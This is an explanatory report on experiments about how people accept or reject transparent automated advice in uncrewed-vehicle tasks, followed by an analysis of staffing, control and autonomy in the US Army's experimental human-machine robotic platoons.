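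That experiment measured what people knew about the machine but did not test whether they took its advice. Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) tested that in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*. Participants directed a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles, and for each mission the software recommended one plan and offered an alternative. They completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. In three of each eight, the recommended plan was wrong because of outside information, such as an intelligence report or the commander's intent.

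Performance and trust rose with transparency, but workload and response time did not. Earlier research had found that transparency improved decisions but made them take more time and effort. The 2018 review cites one such study, in which people classified targets more accurately when they could see how reliable the sensors were, but took longer and reported a higher workload.

### One trial of the vehicle selection task

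Psychologists at the University of Western Australia have used the same arrangement, a recommended plan and an alternative, in a long series of experiments designed in consultation with Australian defence researchers. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) describes the task in detail.

The participant sees a map with a search area and two uncrewed vehicles, and has to send the better one. Each vehicle is scored on how long it will take to arrive, how easily others could discover it, and how much fuel it will use, with lower scores being better. The weight of each score changes from mission to mission. Symbols on the map mark conditions, such as rain, that raise or lower a vehicle's score only if they lie on its path.

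The numbers in this example are invented, but they follow the rules of the task:

| Score | Weight | Aircraft | Ground vehicle | Better vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to arrive | 45% | 20, plus 10 for a storm on its path = 30 | 26 | Ground vehicle |
| Ease of discovery | 45% | 50 | 40 | Ground vehicle |
| Fuel use | 10% | 30 | 35 | Aircraft |

The ground vehicle is better on scores that carry 90% of the weight, so it is the right choice. Suppose the software, called the Recommender, does not account for the storm. It uses 20 for the aircraft's time instead of 30, which makes the aircraft better on time and fuel, which together carry 55% of the weight. It therefore recommends the aircraft as Plan A and lists the ground vehicle as Plan B.

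The participant has 25 seconds to choose, and running out of time counts as a mistake. Afterwards the screen shows whether the advice and the choice were right, and the participant rates the workload from 1 to 10.

With low transparency, the participant sees a table whose rows are taller for scores with more weight. This corresponds roughly to the first level of the model. With high transparency, the table also labels the better and poorer vehicle on each score, and bar graphs show how the software calculated each number. A symbol above a bar marks any condition the software included, with the amount it added or subtracted.

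In the example, the bar for the aircraft's time would show 20 minutes, with no storm symbol above it. A participant who compared the graph with the map could find the mistake without redoing the whole calculation. But if the storm added only four minutes, the aircraft would still arrive first, in 24 minutes against 26, and Plan A would be right even though the software had missed the storm. The researchers included trials like this so that participants couldn't simply reject the advice whenever they found an error.

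### Scoring sensitivity and bias

Someone who accepts everything will accept all the right advice, which tells a researcher nothing about judgement. The scoring therefore combines two rates. *H* is the share of right advice that a person accepts, and *F* is the share of wrong advice that the same person accepts. Then:

sensitivity: d′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

bias: c = −½[z(*H*) + z(*F*)]

The function z converts a rate into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. A rate of 50% gives 0, 84% gives about 1, and 16% gives about −1. Sensitivity is zero if a person accepts right and wrong advice equally often, and it grows as the two rates move apart. Bias is zero if the person accepts wrong advice as often as they reject right advice. A negative bias means the person leans towards accepting.

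Suppose an operator accepts 80% of right advice and 40% of wrong advice. The z values for these rates are 0.84 and −0.25, so sensitivity (d′) is 1.09 and bias (c) is −0.29. The operator then gets a new display and accepts 90% of right advice, but still 40% of wrong advice. The third row shows the result if sensitivity had improved by the same amount with no change in bias.

| Case | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | d′ | c |
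|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old display | 80% | 40% | 1.09 | −0.29 |
| New display | 90% | 40% | 1.53 | −0.51 |
| New display, same bias as before | 86% | 32% | 1.53 | −0.29 |

With the new display, sensitivity is much better, but the operator catches no more of the machine's errors than before. The improvement comes entirely from less disuse, meaning that the operator rejects correct advice less often. A paper could truthfully report that the display made people use the automation more accurately, and a reader worried about misuse could easily be more reassured than the results justify.

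Such a result has two possible explanations. The display may have helped operators confirm right advice but not find mistakes. Or it may have helped with both, but operators relaxed their checking just enough to cancel the gain on wrong advice. We can't tell from these scores which explanation is correct.

### What transparency changed

The 2024 experiment that produced this pattern, by Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, tested 131 undergraduates with an average age of 20. After 20 practice missions without advice, each student did 100 missions with low transparency and 100 with high. Half did the high-transparency missions first. The advice was right 75% of the time, and the researchers told the students that the software was "only reasonably reliable". The software also displayed its confidence in each recommendation to 67 of the students, but not to the other 64.

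| Measure | Confidence hidden, low transparency | Confidence hidden, high transparency | Confidence shown, low transparency | Confidence shown, high transparency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 85% | 91% | 87% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 72% | 73% | 72% | 73% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.79 | 2.18 | 1.83 | 2.13 |
| Bias (c) | −0.23 | −0.40 | −0.27 | −0.39 |
| Time for a correct decision | 11.9 seconds | 10.7 seconds | 11.4 seconds | 10.7 seconds |
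| Workload (1–10) | 4.6 | 4.3 | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Trust (1–5) | 2.3 | 2.6 | 2.5 | 2.6 |

The d′ and c values are averages of the students' individual scores, so they differ slightly from values calculated from the average rates. Another table in the paper has the two acceptance rates swapped, but the text and the other results agree with the figures here.

Transparency significantly improved every measure in the table except bias and the rejection of wrong advice. Bias also changed significantly, but whether that was an improvement is a separate question. In each set of 100 missions, students accepted about four more of the 75 right recommendations with high transparency, and about seven of the 25 wrong ones with either display. Workload fell by only about 0.3 points on a ten-point scale.

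The practice missions give a rough baseline, since students did them without advice and chose the right vehicle in 82% to 84% of them. With low transparency, students were right in about 82% or 83% of missions and decided two or three seconds faster. With high transparency, they were right in about 87%. The practice missions came first and there were only 20 of them, so students might have done better without advice once they knew the task. The comparison still suggests that advice without reasons helped little when people could do the job themselves.

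### How much bias is too much

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft warn designers that transparency may lead people to rely too much on wrong advice, but their results support this only weakly. The students did not accept more wrong advice with high transparency. A lower c indicates a greater tendency to accept advice, but c also falls whenever people accept more correct advice (*H*) and the same amount of wrong advice (*F*), so a fall in c alone does not show that they rely too much on wrong advice.

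Leaning towards acceptance is also sensible when the advice is usually right. If the advice is right with probability *p* and every mistake costs the same, signal detection theory gives the best bias as:

best c = ln[(1 − *p*)/*p*]/d′

With advice that is right 75% of the time and the students' average sensitivity of 1.81 at low transparency, the best value for bias is −0.61. Their average was −0.25, so they were rejecting advice too often. At high transparency, the best value was −0.51 and the students averaged about −0.40, which is much closer. By this measure, the shift in bias was an improvement.

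In military work, rejecting good advice and accepting bad advice are rarely equally harmful. Rejecting a good recommendation might delay a search by ten minutes, while accepting a bad one might mean losing the vehicle. If accepting wrong advice is three times as harmful as rejecting right advice, the best bias in this experiment would be zero, and the students moved further from zero. A force therefore can't judge from a bias score alone whether its operators are too trusting. Its commanders, rather than psychologists, have to decide how much worse one mistake is than the other.

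### Displaying the software's confidence

If software's confidence is lower when it is more likely to be wrong, displaying that confidence ought to help operators decide which advice to check. In the 2024 experiment, the software labelled half of its recommendations "highly confident", of which 90% were right, and the other half "somewhat confident", of which 60% were right. The students had learned what both labels meant.

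Confidence information had no overall effect on accuracy, speed, workload or trust, although the students did use it. When advice was labelled "highly confident", they accepted 91% of right advice, compared with 87% when it was labelled "somewhat confident". But they rejected only 64% of wrong advice, compared with 74%, and decided 1.7 seconds faster. The label changed how willing students were to accept advice but didn't help them tell right advice from wrong, and the effects roughly cancelled out over the whole session.

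Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft found no support for their idea that low confidence might prompt people to examine the bar graphs more closely, so that the two kinds of information would work better together. Wrong advice given with high confidence is the most worrying case, because people check least then. Only five in every 100 recommendations were of this kind, so the 64% figure is based on ten trials per student.

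An earlier experiment by McGuirl and Sarter had a better result. Pilots used software that advised them about ice on the aircraft, and those who could see its changing confidence were less prone to accept wrong advice. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft point to a likely reason for the difference. In the icing experiment, advice with low confidence was right only 25% of the time, so pilots could do well by doing the opposite, and some reported doing so. Doing the opposite of advice that is right 60% of the time would make things worse. Confidence information seems most useful when it separates advice that is almost certainly right from advice that is probably wrong, which is possible only if the software predicts its own mistakes well.

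### Advice on avoiding a collision

*Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) reports similar results from a task in which psychology students steered a simulated ship remotely on their own computers. As another ship approached, software called Caskade recommended turning left, turning right or staying on course, and the student had eight seconds to respond.

In one experiment, 56 students received recommended turns from Caskade, and half of them also saw its confidence as a percentage. Those who saw the percentage followed 75% of all recommendations and 61% of the wrong ones, compared with 72% and 51% for the others. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the results give no evidence that the percentages helped students catch errors.

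The test was rather weak because the percentages students saw didn't vary much, ranging from 65% to 69% on hard problems and from 75% to 80% on easy ones. Caskade's advice was actually right 59% of the time on the hard problems, not much better than a coin toss, and every time on the easy ones. Students could hardly have guessed from the percentages that the difference was so large.

The students also followed Caskade less on hard problems (64%) than on easy ones (81%). Pharmer and colleagues had predicted the opposite, because people might want more help with difficult problems. Some of the drop is reasonable because Caskade made more mistakes on hard problems. But students also followed fewer of its correct recommendations on hard problems than on moderate ones. Pharmer and colleagues think the errors had damaged trust, and suggest the students may also have been overconfident in their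 own judgement.

Explaining the software beforehand looked more promising. The international collision rules generally have a ship turn right and pass behind the other ship. In an earlier study, Caskade had ignored this rule, and students followed only 48% of its correct recommendations to turn left. The researchers then added the rule to Caskade's calculation, alongside safety and efficiency, and told 72 students about the change. These students followed 61% of the correct recommendations to turn left. They also followed less of the wrong advice, 68% compared with 85%.

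Designers want to reduce disuse and misuse together, and few of the other experiments did both. However, the comparison is between separate groups in separate studies, and the software changed along with the explanation. Each student also saw only four wrong recommendations. A proper test would give two groups the same software and explain it to only one of them. It would be worth running because a few minutes of briefing costs far less than redesigning a display.

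Pharmer and colleagues also compared how much people said they trusted Caskade with how often they followed it. The correlation was 0.45 in the experiment with 72 students, and 0.59 and 0.67 in the two groups of the other experiment. Squaring these figures shows that stated trust accounted for between 20% and 45% of the variation in how often people followed Caskade. A navy can therefore learn only a limited amount about how its crews will use a new system by asking how much they trust it.

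### Letting operators ask for more information

If people overlook mistakes in advice because they don't read the reasons for it properly, they might read the reasons more carefully after choosing to see them. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues tested this in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (2025), using the vehicle selection task with advice that was right 80% of the time. In the first experiment, 73 students looked at the weights and the conditions on the map for six seconds, then chose low or high transparency for that mission. In the second, 88 students started each mission with low transparency and could click for more. Both experiments also included missions with transparency fixed at low or high.

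Students chose high transparency for 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second, although it took no extra time and cost them no money. Of the 161 students, 33 never chose it and 16 always did. In the first experiment, they chose it more often for missions they rated as difficult. Higher stakes made no significant difference, even though a mistake on a high-risk mission reduced the student's bonus by more.

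Letting students choose whether to see the extra information did not make them more accurate than either fixed display did. In the first experiment, they also rated their workload higher when they had to choose. Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that students may not have been good enough at judging when they needed help. The researchers could not test this properly, because students mostly asked for the extra information on missions where they were more likely to make mistakes anyway.

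Fixed high transparency did not significantly improve sensitivity in either experiment, which was surprising given the earlier results. Tatasciore and colleagues therefore pooled these two experiments with four earlier ones. Across all six, high transparency improved sensitivity, speed, workload and trust. Sensitivity improved because operators accepted correct advice more often, but they did not reject wrong advice significantly more often. This is the best-supported finding of the series, although the same laboratory ran all six experiments with much the same task.

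Practice may explain some of the inconsistency. In the second experiment, students with high transparency did no better than those with low transparency in the first 50 missions. In the last 50, high transparency improved both sensitivity and speed. A crew probably won't benefit from a more transparent display on the first day, so a short trial could lead a force to reject a useful design.

In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), the software told students whose trust seemed inappropriate to take their time and check the display carefully. This feedback did not make their use of the advice more accurate either, but transparency again did.

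The recommendation itself may be part of the problem. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025) compared missions in which the software recommended a vehicle with missions in which it only supplied information. Participants chose faster and more accurately with a recommendation, but they were worse at telling whether the software's information was correct. They seem to have examined the information less closely once they had an answer. Removing the recommendation would not be a good solution, however, because extra information significantly improved people's choices only when it came with a recommendation.

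### When wrong advice is rare

Wrong advice was common in most of these experiments because researchers need enough errors to measure how people respond to them. In the 2024 experiment, a quarter of the recommendations were wrong. A force would be unlikely to buy software that unreliable. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) tested what happens when errors are less common. Its 193 participants, who were students and members of the public, used software that was 65% or 90% reliable, with medium or high transparency.

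Transparency helped most with the less reliable software. With the medium-transparency display, people accepted less of the correct advice when the software was often wrong. With the high-transparency display, they accepted about as much of it from poor software as from good software, presumably because they could see for themselves when the advice was right.

With the high-transparency display, people rejected 76% of wrong advice from the less reliable software but only 65% from the more reliable software. Gegoff and colleagues think people examined the reasons for the advice less closely when errors were rarer. The evidence for this is fairly weak, because neither the overall effect of reliability on rejection nor its interaction with transparency was significant. People with the medium-transparency display rejected 67% of wrong advice from the more reliable software, so the high-transparency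 display did not stop people accepting wrong advice, but it probably did little to cause the problem.

Operators might not still catch 65% of mistakes if the software were right 99% of the time. Suppose it makes 1,000 recommendations, of which ten are wrong. An operator who behaved like the students with high transparency in the 2024 experiment would catch about seven of the ten, but would also reject about 89 of the 990 right ones. Accepting every recommendation would produce far fewer mistakes.

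According to the formula for the best bias, an operator with the same sensitivity who was trying to make the fewest mistakes would accept about 86% of the wrong advice. Accepting wrong advice from very reliable software is therefore not always a sign of laziness. If a commander needs operators to catch more of the rare errors, the force must tolerate many needless rejections or give operators a much better way to check the advice.

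Experts might be better at checking machine advice. A submariner knows that a merchant ship is unlikely to be making 40 knots, and an operator who has heard the commander's intent can reject a plan that conflicts with it, as participants had to do in Mercado and colleagues' experiment. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft cite studies of experts, such as nuclear power plant operators and ship navigators, that generally found transparency improved performance. But these experts were often supervising automation instead of judging individual recommendations, so the studies don't show whether experts would catch more wrong advice. Experience can also discourage checking, because someone who has seen 500 right recommendations in a row has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong.

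The students had two other advantages that operators at sea or in a command post may lack. The map was always correct, so they could find every mistake by comparing it with the software's graph. If a real sensor misses a storm, the storm will be missing from both the map and the graph, and even a fully transparent display will look consistent. The students also found out after every mission whether the advice had been right. An operator who sends the slower of two vehicles may never learn that the other would have arrived sooner, which makes it hard to judge how far to trust the software.

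Units could supply some of this feedback in training by planting wrong recommendations and telling operators afterwards which ones they had missed. But planting too many may teach operators to reject a great deal of good advice, for example if a tenth of the advice is wrong in training and only a hundredth is wrong in service.

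## Putting robots into land units

Unlike a student doing the same task, a soldier in the field who is using a map on a screen to compare two vehicles needs somebody else to watch the treeline. DefenseScoop's *How soldiers wrestled with drones in the Mojave Desert* (2026) describes a scout at Fort Irwin, the US Army's desert training centre in California, who sat on a case wearing video goggles and told a sergeant to wipe the dust off his drone's lens. The small drone was occupying two soldiers, and neither was well placed to guard the other. The scouts had spent the previous few days carrying the new equipment up rocky hills.

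### What a platoon has to add

The simplest way to protect operators is to keep them at a distance. *Human-Machine Integration* (Young and Winstead, 2025) describes the US Army's first robotics platoon, which belonged to a company that Young commanded. Its drone operators stayed behind the foremost friendly troops and flew their aircraft ahead of them. Other operators couldn't always stay back. When a rifle platoon had to clear a building, robot dog operators went in with the lead squad to tell it what was behind a wall or up a flight of stairs. While they looked at their screens, the operators depended on the rest of the squad to notice anything else.

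The robots also need people to keep them running. If each of four robots needs a fresh battery every four hours (an invented figure), the platoon must charge, carry and fit 24 batteries a day, which takes people, a generator and fuel. When a robot breaks down or gets stuck, a soldier may have to retrieve it from an area that was considered too dangerous for soldiers. Breaking Defense's *Army eyeing first Human Machine Integrated Formations in 2027* reports that Lieutenant General Robert Rasch, who ran the office developing the Army's robotic units, wants equipment tough enough to work without "a whole bunch of contractors". That suggests exercises have relied on civilian help that a platoon in combat would lack.

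Radio capacity is harder to see but just as limited. A remotely driven robot continuously sends back video and receives steering commands, so it needs a share of the radio spectrum. Neighbouring systems that use the same share can interfere with each other. Young and Winstead want units at every level from platoon to brigade to plan their frequencies. They also want drones to have set heights and times, to keep them clear of crewed aircraft.

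With help from manufacturers' staff, soldiers in the robotics platoon became proficient with all of the equipment in a week and mastered it, including fixing faults, in about two. They then had to learn how to fight with it, first by walking through plans without troops and then against a live opponent. Leaders need training too, and in 2026 the Army began testing a three-week course for them, according to the U.S. Army's *Fort Benning trains Army leaders to integrate robotic and autonomous systems* (2026). Fletcher's *US Army creates robotics technician job to focus on drone warfare* (2026) reports that the Army has also created the job of robotics technician, whose holders will advise commanders.

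### A platoon with four robots

Suppose a platoon has 36 soldiers. Six of them lead it, run its radios and treat the wounded, which leaves 30 to fight, keep watch, dig, carry and rest. The platoon then receives four ground robots and two drones, but no extra people.

The figures in the table are illustrative. Two guards protect each group of operators. In the first two arrangements, the operators work from two positions so that one shell can't hit them all. In the third, they all work from the same position.

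| Job | Two operators per ground robot | One operator per ground robot | One operator for all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating ground robots | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| Operating drones | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Guarding operators | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Batteries and repairs | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Total** | **16** | **12** | **7** |
| **Left for other tasks, out of 30** | **14** | **18** | **23** |

With two operators per ground robot, the platoon gives up more than half of its available soldiers. Better software could cut the number of ground robot operators from eight to one, but the total number of soldiers needed would fall only from 16 to seven, because the platoon would still need people to operate the drones, guard the operators and keep the batteries charged. The fan-out figure that manufacturers quote covers only the first row.

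The table covers a single shift. Running everything day and night with two operators per ground robot would take a second set of ten operators, leaving only four of the 30 soldiers for other work.

Any work that the robots take over from the platoon helps offset this. General James Rainey, then head of Army Futures Command, gave an example at a meeting reported by Military Times. Four soldiers carry one casualty on a stretcher, so four casualties need 16 soldiers. A robot could carry all four stretchers along a route entered beforehand, with a medic alongside. Even with an operator and two guards, this would free 12 soldiers during the evacuation.

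The case for using robots to save manpower is much stronger for carrying loads than for shooting. If an armed robot needs two soldiers to drive it and fire its machine gun, it saves one person at most, since an ordinary machine gun crew is only two or three. It does let the crew operate the gun from somewhere else.

An army can avoid taking soldiers from its rifle platoons by adding people along with the robots. Rainey sketched a tank company of 14 tanks with four robots, ten more soldiers and a couple of armoured carriers. That is two and a half extra soldiers per robot, and the Army would still have to recruit them or take them from somewhere else.

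### The experimental platoons of 2023 and 2024

The US Army calls such units human-machine integrated formations. In September 2023 it chose an experimental infantry company at Fort Moore, Georgia, to set up the first robotics platoon. In a practice assault that Rainey described, 20 soldiers and four robotic vehicles crossed open ground to a building. Robots laid a smoke screen and jammed enemy signals, small drones dropped camera robots on the roofs and flew through windows, and robot dogs searched inside. A second platoon, at Fort Irwin, was to work with armoured units, but it concentrated on defence at first because the robots couldn't keep up with tanks.

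Young and Winstead give the infantry platoon's organisation in enough detail to count people against machines.

| Part of the platoon | Soldiers | Equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | 4 | Two light vehicles for the leader and the sergeant |
| Air section | 5 | A reconnaissance drone, a drone that drops munitions, and munitions that circle before striking |
| Ground section | 9 | Three armed ground robots, two robot dogs and two small drones |

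Each armed robot had two soldiers, a team leader who fired the gun and an operator who drove. The dog operators flew the small drones when they weren't using the dogs, mainly to look into hollows that the armed robots couldn't see. They had this extra job because the armed robots couldn't move with their camera masts raised. All 18 soldiers were infantry, and Young and Winstead regard the arrangement as the minimum that would work.

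The platoon joined a large exercise at Fort Irwin in March 2024. Defense News reported that the Army brought more than 240 pieces of technology and at one point jammed itself, which made a friendly drone swarm fall out of the sky. Engineers fixed this by turning on software that managed Wi-Fi routing. In another trial, a robot fired an explosive line meant to clear a path through a minefield, but the line did not explode.

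The platoon's own account is more favourable. Young and Winstead report that the air section destroyed entire enemy platoons and armoured vehicles before any soldier fired a shot, and that the drones coped with fairly strong wind. The ground robots drew fire that would otherwise have fallen on soldiers. The kills were counted under exercise rules, and the article includes no count of casualties avoided and no comparison with an ordinary platoon. Young also had an obvious interest in the idea's success. Still, the enemy was a professional opposing force free to choose its own tactics, which made the exercise a better test than a scripted demonstration.

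Young and Winstead report that ground robots needed to be tougher, needed more power and couldn't operate far from their controllers. A drone acting as a radio relay extended the robots' range, and Young and Winstead would like an aircraft dedicated to this. But a relay drone needs its own batteries and probably its own operator, and an enemy can jam or shoot down the relay instead of attacking the robot.

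One difficulty was that soldiers in the lead rifle platoon often opened fire too early, before the ground robots had met the enemy. A force that buys robots to take the first shots has to train its soldiers to hold their fire, which goes against most of what infantry learn.

The cavalry platoon with four robotic combat vehicles also needed more people than planned. Lacdan reports that by September 2024 it had added a third control vehicle, partly because the platoon had to work on several radio networks at once.

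### A breach with one operator per drone

A more recent exercise used cheaper machines. In April 2026, a brigade of the 101st Airborne Division practised a "robotic breach" at Fort Polk, Louisiana, in which robots had to clear a path through mined wire and trenches before the infantry arrived. According to Breaking Defense's *How one US Army brigade is learning to sacrifice robots* (2026), drones first simulated an attack on the enemy's jammers. Five waves of five drones followed, some attacking bunkers and vehicles and others dropping smoke. Two ground robots then brought up 28-pound charges to blast openings in the wire.

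The brigade's commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, judged the breach a success and said the robots had done what his soldiers asked of them. He had kept his riflemen in reserve until he needed them. But each drone had its own operator. In a separate exercise during the same period at Fort Polk, one soldier tried to fly three, which Bell said "didn't work that well". During later tests in Montana, one of his companies managed three to five drones per operator with fewer problems, and he wants each operator to control 15 to 30.

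A wave of five drones occupies five operators only briefly, which a brigade can manage. The supply of drones was a bigger worry. Soldiers had built the drones themselves for about $750 each, and Bell said his brigade could make a decent number in a week but nowhere near the 1,000 he might need. Building them takes soldiers away from the rifle squads, though a factory could easily do this work instead.

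These exercises show whether robots can carry out a breach, but not whether they do it better. *From manned breach to robotic maneuver* (Mashack, An and Walz, 2026) describes a more useful design from Camp Grayling, Michigan, where Army Reserve engineers compared an ordinary breach with a robotic one and recorded time, fuel, manpower and mission effectiveness. The article gives no results. If the manpower count includes guards, battery carriers and the people who recover stuck robots, these measurements could replace the invented figures in the platoon table.

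### Designing the control station

The Army's early designs for armoured units put the operators inside a vehicle, where armour provides some of the protection that guards otherwise would. *Human-Autonomy Teaming Essential Research Program Project 2* (Perelman, Lakhmani and Wright, 2020) describes a laboratory mock-up from that period, in which seven people shared one crewed vehicle and controlled two robots. Two people operated each robot, two ran the crewed vehicle, and a commander sat at the front. Each person had three touchscreens, a steering yoke, pedals, a keyboard and a mouse. Any station could log in to any vehicle in the platoon, so a crew could redistribute the work during a mission.

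Perelman and colleagues expected that driving the robots off-road might raise the crew's workload to an unacceptable level. The robots' software at the time could follow points along a road, but someone had to steer by hand across country. Keeping several vehicles in formation would also require manual steering. The researchers also expected that operators would have to translate directions on a map into directions from the robot's point of view, and that spoken reports would overload the radio channel. They proposed remedies including a better route planner and warnings that crews could hear or feel, because their eyes were already busy.

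*Warfighter Systems Integration of Robotic Combat Vehicle Controllers* (Cheng, 2025) describes an Army experiment on which controller a robot's operator should hold. The participants were 20 active-duty soldiers, almost all infantrymen, with an average age of about 24. The soldiers tried seven controllers for driving a simulated robot around an obstacle course and five for shooting at 20 stationary targets, which appeared one at a time. Four controllers appeared in both tasks.

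| Measure | Significant or reported differences |
|---|---|
| Time to finish the course | Controllers C3 and C5 were faster than C4 |
| Collisions | C3 and C7 caused fewer than C1 and C4 |
| Time to hit all targets | C3 was faster than C8 |
| Rounds fired | No significant difference |

The soldiers preferred controller C8 for shooting, although they shot better with C3. Cheng concludes that what soldiers like may be the opposite of what helps them, so the Army should measure both. The evidence for the difference in shooting performance may be weak, because the chart that reports it includes a looser threshold (p < 0.09) as well as the usual one (p < 0.05). But the soldiers also drove well with C3, so it is a sensible choice if an operator has to use one controller for both jobs.

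The experiment tested the controllers fairly but put little strain on the operators. The soldiers took no return fire, their targets stayed still, and they had no other tasks. Cheng wants later studies to add fatigue, more realistic targets and sensory conflict, which happens when an operator's body feels one vehicle moving while the screen shows the view from another. Testing whether operators hear a shouted warning during the task would be just as useful.

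Operators have had to learn a different controller for nearly every machine. Rasch wants to combine these controllers, ideally into one. The Army plans slightly different versions for infantry and armoured units. Infantry would carry something like the smartphone system they already use for maps and messages, while armoured crews would use a station in the back of a personnel carrier. Infantry operators have no armour but, unlike those in the carrier, can look up and see what is happening nearby.

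### Does anyone know whether robots reduce workload?

Officials often say they intend robots to lighten the soldier's load, mentally as well as physically. Shephard Media's *US Army to field first human-machine platoon in two years* lists a lower cognitive and physical burden among the aims of the new formations. Cheng's briefing also says that one purpose of putting robots into units is to reduce cognitive burden, and Rainey said machines would unburden soldiers so that they could do their own jobs better.

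Cheng measured speed, collisions, shooting and preference, but not workload. The comparison at Camp Grayling records how many people a breach takes, not how hard each of them works. Young and Winstead report no workload scores from the robotics platoon. The cavalry platoon's third control vehicle and the failed attempt to fly three drones at once suggest operators were, if anything, overloaded.

The Chalmers thesis and the West Point pilot study each compared one way of working with ground robots against another in the laboratory. Neither had a group that did the job without robots, so they can't show whether adding robots makes a soldier's work easier.

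The claim that robots lighten soldiers' physical load is easier to believe, at least for some machines. The Army's small transport robot is meant to carry weight that soldiers would otherwise carry on their backs. But drones, goggles and spare batteries add to the load when scouts have to carry them up a hill.

It wouldn't be difficult to test this directly. Two similar platoons could carry out the same mission, one with robots and one without, then swap equipment and repeat it on different ground. Researchers could give a detection response task to the leaders, operators, guards and riflemen. They should report each group separately, because the platoon's average could stay the same while the riflemen's load fell and the platoon leader's doubled. Young and Winstead's platoon leader had to coordinate air and ground robots with each other and with the infantry behind them, which sounds like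 a lot of extra work for one person.

### What terrain and jamming do to autonomy

Hopes of lowering workload depend largely on robots that drive themselves, but off-road driving has been persistently difficult to automate. *The Army’s Robotic Combat Vehicle (RCV) Program* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) quotes one official as saying, after the Army tested off-road driving software in June 2024, that "industry is nowhere near where people think".

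The software has improved since then. The Washington Times (2026) reports that an uncrewed Ripsaw M5, a tracked vehicle running Overland AI's software, cleared mines autonomously in a demonstration. Army Times' *Army picks 3 startups to fast-track self-driving squad vehicle* describes a contest to put self-driving software on infantry vehicles, with soldiers due to evaluate the prototypes in May 2026. Federal News Network's *Army creates new formations to test autonomous warfare* (2026) quotes Alex Miller, the Army's chief technology officer, as saying in October that "surely your Army can figure this out" if the small Coco robots that deliver goods in cities can find their way.

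The comparison is encouraging about navigation but leaves out most of the difficulties of military use. A delivery robot travels on pavement, with no trenches dug across its route, and a person can walk up to it if it stops. The breach at Fort Polk succeeded, but Bell said the ground robots needed to become more robust on different kinds of terrain "so they don't get stuck there", and that his soldiers needed more practice driving them.

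Jamming is a separate problem, but it makes rough ground harder for robots to cross. When the link fails, a robot that drives well by itself can carry on for a while, but one that can't steer itself around a fallen tree gets stuck. So the less a robot can do by itself, the more an enemy gains by jamming it. The brigade at Fort Polk dealt with this by attacking the jammers first, though it had to use drones to do so.

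The U.S. Army's *CPE Mission Autonomy Overview* (2026), from the office responsible for the service's ground autonomy, lists power, spectrum, bandwidth and electronic warfare among the main challenges. Rasch's office was working on backup networks because he didn't want a robot to wander off the battlefield or fall under enemy control.

The worst case matters more for staffing than the demonstration does. In its own plan, the Army expects the first formations to have limited autonomy, with more soldiers steering the robots from a shorter distance, so they will look more like the first column of the platoon table than the last. A platoon that had cut its operators to one would be in serious difficulty if mud stopped all four robots at once. Operators closer to the enemy also need more guards, at the moment when the platoon has the fewest people to spare.

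### Where the American programme stands in late 2026

The Army has stopped developing the Robotic Combat Vehicle but hasn't abandoned the idea of a robotic platoon. The program began with light, medium and heavy models, which the Army had cut to a single design by 2024. It planned to deliver the first vehicles to a unit in fiscal 2028. Textron's Ripsaw 3 had reportedly won the competition by March 2025, but in May the Army decided to halt the work. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Army didn't want to commit to one company and pay almost $3 million per vehicle.

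Defense Daily's *Army Ends ITEP, FTUAS, RCV Development, HAC-D Seeks Details On Planned Cuts* reports that two senior officials confirmed the cancellation. The Congressional Research Service described the Army as pursuing a cheaper approach to robotic vehicles rather than giving up on them. Both descriptions are fair. IDGA's *From RCV to UGCRV the Army Resets Its Unmanned Ground Strategy* describes a successor effort, begun by August 2025, with a limit of $650,000 per vehicle.

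Price was one reason, and another was the threat from small attack drones, which Brigadier General Anthony Gibbs, who heads the new autonomy office, said had changed what an expensive ground vehicle could survive. Inside Unmanned Systems reported his talk in *The Army Is Building Its Autonomy Enterprise From the Integration Up*. The Army now prefers machines cheap enough to lose. This makes sense for the budget, but it doesn't necessarily reduce the number of soldiers needed, because twenty robots that each need a driver take more soldiers from a battalion than four.

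The plan for human-machine platoons continued after the change. In August 2025, Rasch said that two platoons' worth of existing robots would get new commercial software and return to soldiers between October and December 2026, for use in an exercise at Fort Irwin. He complained that one robot needed four operators and said he wanted one operator to control four robots, according to Breaking Defense's *Army negotiating contract for autonomy software for robotic initiative* (2025). In October 2025, the drone maker AeroVironment announced that it had won the contract for the planning and control software, in *AV Awarded U.S. Army RCCTO Contract for Kinesis* (2025).

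The deadline for fielding a first platoon has not passed, because fiscal 2027 runs from October 2026 to the end of September 2027. It isn't publicly clear whether soldiers have received the upgraded robots. If they have, the first platoon will be an early version, since the plan adds autonomy in stages until fiscal 2030, with attack missions coming after reconnaissance and concealment.

The organisation around the programme has changed twice in a year. Gibbs's office opened in February 2026 to deliver complete packages, so that units no longer have to make separate robots, radios and controllers work together. Defense News' *Recap* (2026) reports that the Army ordered the creation of a Futures and Autonomous Systems Command on 1 October. At Gibbs's talk, a man who had worked on Army robotics for years asked whether this was "just another reset". Gibbs answered that private investment had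 produced far more usable technology than earlier programmes had. That is a reasonable answer about the machines, but it does not address who will guard the operators and carry the batteries.

### Ukraine's robots and their crews

Ukraine has had to work out these arrangements in combat. Breaking Defense's article on the Fort Polk exercise says Ukrainian ground robots have mostly evacuated casualties and carried supplies. These are the jobs in which a robot most clearly saves people, as Rainey's stretcher example suggests. Reports of robots in assaults became more common in the months before the article was published, and in a few cases uncrewed systems took Russian positions with no infantry nearby.

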